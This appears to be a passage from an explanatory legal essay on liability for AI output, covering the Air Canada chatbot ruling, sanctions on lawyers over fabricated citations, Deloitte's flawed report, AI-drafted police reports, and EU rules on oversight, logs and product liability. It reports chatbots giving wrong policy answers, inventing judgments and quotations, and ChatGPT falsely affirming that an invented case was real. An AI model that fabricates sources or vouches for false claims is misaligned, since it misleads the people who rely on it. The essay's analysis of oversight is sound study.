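In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline argued that it wasn't liable for what its website chatbot had told a customer. Jake Moffatt had asked about reduced fares for bereaved travellers, and the chatbot replied that customers could buy a ticket at the normal price and claim the reduction within 90 days. The airline's policy, on a page linked in the reply, did not allow claims after travel.

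The British Columbia Civil Resolution Tribunal, which decides small claims, rejected Air Canada's argument. It said the airline was in effect treating the chatbot as a separate legal entity, although the chatbot was just part of the website. The tribunal ordered the airline to pay C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees.

The tribunal found Air Canada liable for negligent misrepresentation. The airline owed its customers reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, it had not taken that care, and Moffatt had reasonably relied on the answer. Customers did not have to check one part of the website against another. Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about how the chatbot worked, so the decision doesn't settle whether an audit showing that wrong answers were very rare would have changed the outcome. The tribunal's decisions don't bind other courts, but its reasoning would apply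 closely to the support desk's wrong refund period.

### Lawyers who sign

Courts have dealt with AI errors most often in lawyers' filings. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), a New York lawyer used ChatGPT for research, and it invented several judgments. He asked ChatGPT whether one of the cases was real, and it answered yes. A colleague read the filing for style and signed it without looking up any of the cases.

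Under Rule 11 of the US federal court rules, a lawyer who signs a filing certifies that its legal claims rest on a reasonable inquiry. In a case where two lawyers had relied on invented judgments, the judge saw nothing improper in using a reliable AI tool, but held that lawyers must make sure their filings are accurate. He ordered the two lawyers and their firm to pay $5,000 between them. He penalized them not only for failing to check the judgments but also for bad faith, which he found partly because the lawyers had stood by the judgments after the court questioned them.

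In *Noland v. Land of the Free* (2025), a California Court of Appeal case, a lawyer had ChatGPT improve his drafts and then used other AI tools to check the result for errors, which is close to using a separate validator. He did not read the final text before filing it. Of the 23 quotations from judgments in his opening brief, 21 were fabricated. The court ordered him to pay $10,000 and held that a lawyer must personally read and verify every citation. It refused to make him pay the other side's legal fees because the opposing lawyers hadn't noticed the fabrications either.

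Relying on a person instead of software has not excused lawyers from checking citations. In an English case, *Al-Haroun v Qatar National Bank* (2025), a solicitor submitted research that his client had done with AI, and 18 of the 45 cited cases did not exist. The High Court treated checking the citations as the solicitor's job and referred him to his regulator.

In *Johnson v. Dunn* (2025), a federal judge in Alabama reprimanded three lawyers and removed them from the case but did not sanction their firm. One of the lawyers had added citations from ChatGPT to two motions, and neither he nor the two colleagues responsible for the motions checked the citations. The firm had a policy on AI and had acted reasonably to prevent this kind of misconduct.

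Such decisions continued in 2026. In *Fletcher v. Experian*, the US Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit ordered a lawyer to pay $2,500 over a brief with 21 fabricated quotations or serious misstatements. In *Whiting v. City of Athens*, the Sixth Circuit fined two lawyers $15,000 each. The legal researcher Damien Charlotin keeps a database of decisions worldwide that deal with AI-fabricated material, and it passed 1,000 entries during the year. Many of the entries concern people who represented themselves. The count doesn't measure how often lawyers' checks fail, because it leaves out fabrications that nobody noticed and filings that lawyers corrected in time.

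It is fairer to hold a lawyer responsible for a signed filing than to hold a support-desk reviewer responsible for an approved reply, because the lawyer can look up a citation in a few minutes, decides how many cases to take on, and charges the client for the work. The reviewer has ten seconds per reply and none of these advantages.

### A refund without a ruling

The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations paid Deloitte Australia about A$440,000 to review the system that penalises welfare recipients who don't meet their obligations. After the department published the report in 2025, Christopher Rudge, an academic at the University of Sydney, found that it cited works that don't exist. The report also contained an invented quotation from a court judgment. The case never reached a court.

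Deloitte repaid the final instalment of its fee and issued a corrected version disclosing that it had used a GPT-4o model for part of the work. It did not publicly confirm that AI had produced the errors. The department maintained that the report's substance and recommendations had not changed. Whoever checked the report at Deloitte missed the errors, and the public doesn't know who that was or what the check involved. The firm took responsibility towards its client through a settlement, so the case shows what a customer can obtain but establishes no legal rule.

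### Police reports and the missing draft

Someone can go to prison because of a police report, and the officer who wrote it may have to defend it in court. Axon, which makes body cameras and Tasers, sells Draft One, software that drafts reports from body camera audio. The officer fills in marked gaps, edits the text and confirms that it is accurate. Police departments can also have the software insert obvious errors to test whether officers read the draft. This is the planted-error method described earlier, but an officer who removes an absurd sentence may still miss a plausible mistake.

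The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, reported in July 2025 that Axon's Draft One did not keep the original draft. An Axon product manager had said this was deliberate, because stored drafts would create more disclosure problems for police and prosecutors. Once the officer had copied the text into the department's records, nobody could tell which sentences came from the AI. If a report wrongly stated that a suspect had reached for a weapon, the officer could blame the software, and a defence lawyer would have no draft to check that claim against. An auditor also couldn't measure how many errors the software made or how many of them officers corrected.

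California's SB 524, in force since 1 January 2026, prohibits this way of working. It applies to official reports that officers write wholly or partly with AI:

| Subject | What the law requires |
|---|---|
| Disclosure | The report states that AI wrote all or part of it and identifies the program |
| Signature | The officer verifies having reviewed the report and that its facts are true and correct |
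| Drafts | The department keeps the first AI draft for as long as it keeps the final report |
| Audit trail | A record identifies who used the AI and which video and audio it worked from |

The draft does not count as the officer's own statement, so an officer who corrects it hasn't changed their account of events. Keeping the draft may well matter more than the signature, because people often approve things they haven't read closely. The signature shows only that the officer accepted responsibility. Comparing the draft with the final report and the footage can show whether the officer corrected the AI's mistakes. But the law doesn't require anyone to make that comparison, so errors can stay hidden if no defendant challenges the report.

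### The EU's rules on logs and oversight

The European Union's AI Act has more general rules on logs and human oversight, but as of December 2026 they don't yet apply. They cover high-risk systems. Annex III lists sensitive uses that can make a system high-risk, including certain systems for hiring, education, credit scoring and policing. Annex I lists product laws, such as those on medical devices. An AI system is also high-risk if it is a product covered by one of these laws, or a safety component of one, and the product needs an outside assessment.

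The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moved the starting date for the uses in Annex III from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Most products under Annex I have until 2 August 2028. The stated reasons include delays in technical standards and in setting up national authorities. Only one of the harmonised standards for high-risk systems had appeared by October 2026, according to the European Parliament's regularly updated briefing *AI Act* (2025).

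Systems already on the market when the rules start to apply are exempt until their design changes significantly. A hiring tool that goes on sale in November 2027 might therefore never have to comply. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless.

When the rules apply, they will divide the work between the provider and the deployer:

| Article | Who has the duty | Main requirement |
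|---|---|---|
| 12 | Provider | Build the system so that it can automatically record events relevant to risks and monitoring |
| 14 | Provider | Design the system so that people can oversee it effectively, override its output and stop it |
| 19 | Provider | Keep the logs under its control for at least six months |
| 26 | Deployer | Assign competent overseers, monitor the system, and keep the logs under its control for at least six months |

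*Article 14*, the rule on oversight as reproduced by the European Commission, also requires the provider to enable overseers to understand the system's limits and remain aware of automation bias. Evidence on human reviewers suggests that awareness alone will have little effect. The deployer's duties in the Commission's *Article 26* may help more. The deployer must ensure that overseers have the necessary competence, training, authority and support. A pharmacy that allowed ten seconds per reply would struggle to show that it had given its overseers enough support. If the deployer has reason to think the system presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, it must inform the provider and the authorities and suspend use. Neither article expressly requires the deployer to measure how many errors its overseers catch.

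For remote biometric identification, such as matching a face in a crowd, two competent people must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it. In the flight simulations described earlier, crews of two made as many errors as people working alone. Separate checks could do better because neither person can rely on the other, but both may still mistake the same resemblance for a match. National or EU law can exempt police and border authorities from this requirement where it would be disproportionate.

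The European Commission's *Article 12*, the logging rule, gives a detailed list of log contents only for these biometric systems. The list includes the identity of the people who verified a match. Logs for other high-risk systems must support monitoring and help identify risks, but the article doesn't mention rejected outputs, scores or thresholds. A company could perhaps comply with logs that nobody could use to estimate a false rejection rate.

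The minimum retention period of six months, which activeMind.legal's *Article 19* reproduces for providers, is also short. The period has to suit the system's purpose, so it may need to be longer. An organisation that deletes everything after six months will have no record of the output if a claim arrives later.

The support desk's replies about returns are outside all these rules. The pharmacy's dosage service could fall under them if it counts as medical device software that needs an outside assessment, and then its validator might be high-risk too. Under the 2026 amendments, a component has a safety function if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to health and safety. A validator that checks doses would probably have a safety function, but one that checks only politeness would not.

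### When the score is the decision

EU data protection law already applies to some automated verdicts. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. This right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, a law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. In the contract and consent cases, the organisation must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their view and contest the decision.

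An organisation might try to avoid Article 22 by having a person make the final decision. The EU's highest court, the CJEU, limited this in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023). SCHUFA, a German credit agency, scores people on how likely they are to repay a loan. A lender refused a loan to a woman known as OQ after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. When she asked SCHUFA for the underlying data, it gave her the score and broadly explained how it calculates scores, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It also argued that its clients made the actual decisions.

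The court held that calculating the score was itself the decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it. According to the German court that referred the case, banks refused a consumer's loan in almost all cases when the score was insufficient. The judges also wanted to close a gap in protection. If only the bank's refusal counted as the decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain the score, and the bank generally couldn't explain it because it lacked the information.

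As Verfassungsblog (2023) points out, the ruling relies on the finding that banks almost always followed a low score. The court gave no percentage at which reliance becomes strong, so it is unclear how it would rule if staff overruled one rejection in ten. Article 22 concerns who or what makes the decision, so even an accurate score can be an automated decision.

Most of the support desk's verdicts fall outside Article 22 of the GDPR, because rejecting a draft about returns doesn't evaluate the customer or significantly affect them. A validator that rejects a customer's application to pay in instalments might well be covered, even if an employee formally confirms each refusal. Article 22 is one of the few rules discussed here that help people harmed by a false rejection. To use it, they have to know an automated system was involved, and the GDPR requires organisations to tell them.

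The European Commission has proposed changes to the GDPR. They were still under negotiation as of August 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*.

### Product liability from 9 December 2026

The new Product Liability Directive, Directive (EU) 2024/2853, lets injured people claim against a manufacturer without proving that it was careless. They must prove that the product was defective, that they suffered damage, and that the defect caused the damage. EU countries must write the directive into national law by 9 December 2026. It covers products placed on the market or put into service after that date, and the 1985 directive still covers older products.

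The main change for AI systems is that software expressly counts as a product, whether it runs on the customer's computer or the provider's servers. A manufacturer can also be liable for a defect that arises after the sale, such as one caused by an update it controls. If the pharmacy's provider makes the model unsafe by changing it without notice, the provider can't avoid liability by showing that the original version was sound. Companies responsible for the same damage are jointly and severally liable.

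The directive also makes defects easier to prove. A court can order a company to disclose relevant evidence, and if the company refuses, the court presumes the product was defective. It can also presume a defect or a causal link when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that the defect or link is likely. Claimants generally have three years to sue from when they learn of the damage, the defect and the manufacturer's identity, which is far longer than the AI Act's six-month minimum for keeping logs.

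The parents in the dosage case might still lose. A child's hospital stay counts as damage under the directive, which covers death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to private property and loss of private data. But the directive's preamble excludes information from the definition of a product. In *Krone* (2021), decided under the old directive, a newspaper column had told readers to leave grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours, when it should have said minutes. A reader who followed the advice suffered a toxic reaction, but the EU's highest court held that the wrong advice did not make the newspaper a defective product.

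The provider could argue that a wrong dose is likewise only information. The parents could respond that the software that generated and accepted the answer is a product, and that it lacked the safety people are entitled to expect. Their argument seems stronger for a service designed to answer dosage questions than for a general chatbot, but the EU's highest court has not settled the point under the new directive.

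The pharmacy can count as the software's manufacturer if it markets the software under its own name. If it only uses another company's software, it generally doesn't, and the parents would have to sue it under national contract or negligence rules. The European Commission proposed a separate directive to make negligence claims involving AI easier, but withdrew it in 2025.

The loss in *Moffatt* was purely financial, so the directive would not cover it. A customer in that position would still need a claim like the one the tribunal accepted.

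### Approval by a validator as a defence

In the cases about generated content, responsibility fell on a person or organisation that had presented the output as its own:

| Case | Who checked the output | Who bore the consequences | Ground |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Moffatt* | No evidence that anyone did | The airline | Failure to take reasonable care |
| *Mata* | ChatGPT, and a lawyer who read for style | Both lawyers and their firm | Duty to inquire before signing, and bad faith |
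| *Noland* | Other AI tools | The lawyer | Duty to read and verify citations |
| *Al-Haroun* | Nobody | The solicitor | Professional duty to check research |
| *Johnson* | Nobody | Three lawyers, but not their firm | Misconduct by the lawyers |
| Deloitte | Unknown | The firm | Settlement with its client |

The companies that made the AI models were not parties to these disputes, so the cases don't show that those companies are free of liability. The cases also concern only false acceptances, since false rejections are seldom discovered.

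No court in these cases accepted an automated check as a defence, and there appears to be no reported judgment elsewhere in which a validator's approval was enough to excuse the person or company that used the output. The court in *Noland* rejected the defence most clearly, but that case concerns a professional duty to read citations personally, and an ordinary company usually has no equivalent duty to read every message it sends.

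The European Commission (2026) takes a similar position in its guidelines on labelling AI-generated text. Since August 2026, organisations have had to label AI-generated text that they publish to inform the public on matters of public interest. They are exempt if somebody holds editorial responsibility for the text and either a person has reviewed it or an editor has controlled it. Neither automated review nor cursory approval qualifies. The reviewer needs relevant knowledge and must at least check the facts. If an AI system makes substantive changes after the sign-off, the organisation loses the exemption.

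The guidelines don't bind the courts. Text that doesn't qualify for the exemption only has to be labelled. A storm warning on a weather service's public profile would need either the label or a proper human review. The support desk's replies need no label under this rule, because each goes to a single customer.

A good validator can have legal significance even if its approval of a particular output has none. Since 2 December 2026, the AI Act has prohibited providers from selling certain systems that can generate sexual images of people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. If generating such material isn't the system's purpose but is a foreseeable and reproducible result, the provider breaks the rule only if it lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards. The regulation's preamble lists output controls and content filters among the possible safeguards. The safeguards must match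 the state of the art and demonstrably prevent such material or sufficiently reduce its likelihood, and the provider must also correct misuse that people observe or report.

A provider could rely on a well-tested filter here even if the filter had let one prohibited image through, but pointing out that the filter had accepted the image would achieve nothing by itself. Similarly, in *Johnson*, the firm's precautions protected it although its lawyers' filings were wrong.

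The same distinction could help a company accused of negligence. The pharmacy might show that it had audited its validator, sent dosage questions to a pharmacist and corrected known faults. Under strict product liability, such care would not be a defence if the product was defective. Audit records can also be used against the company that keeps them. If they showed that about 100 unfit replies went out every day, some about medicines, the pharmacy could hardly argue that a wrong dose was unforeseeable.
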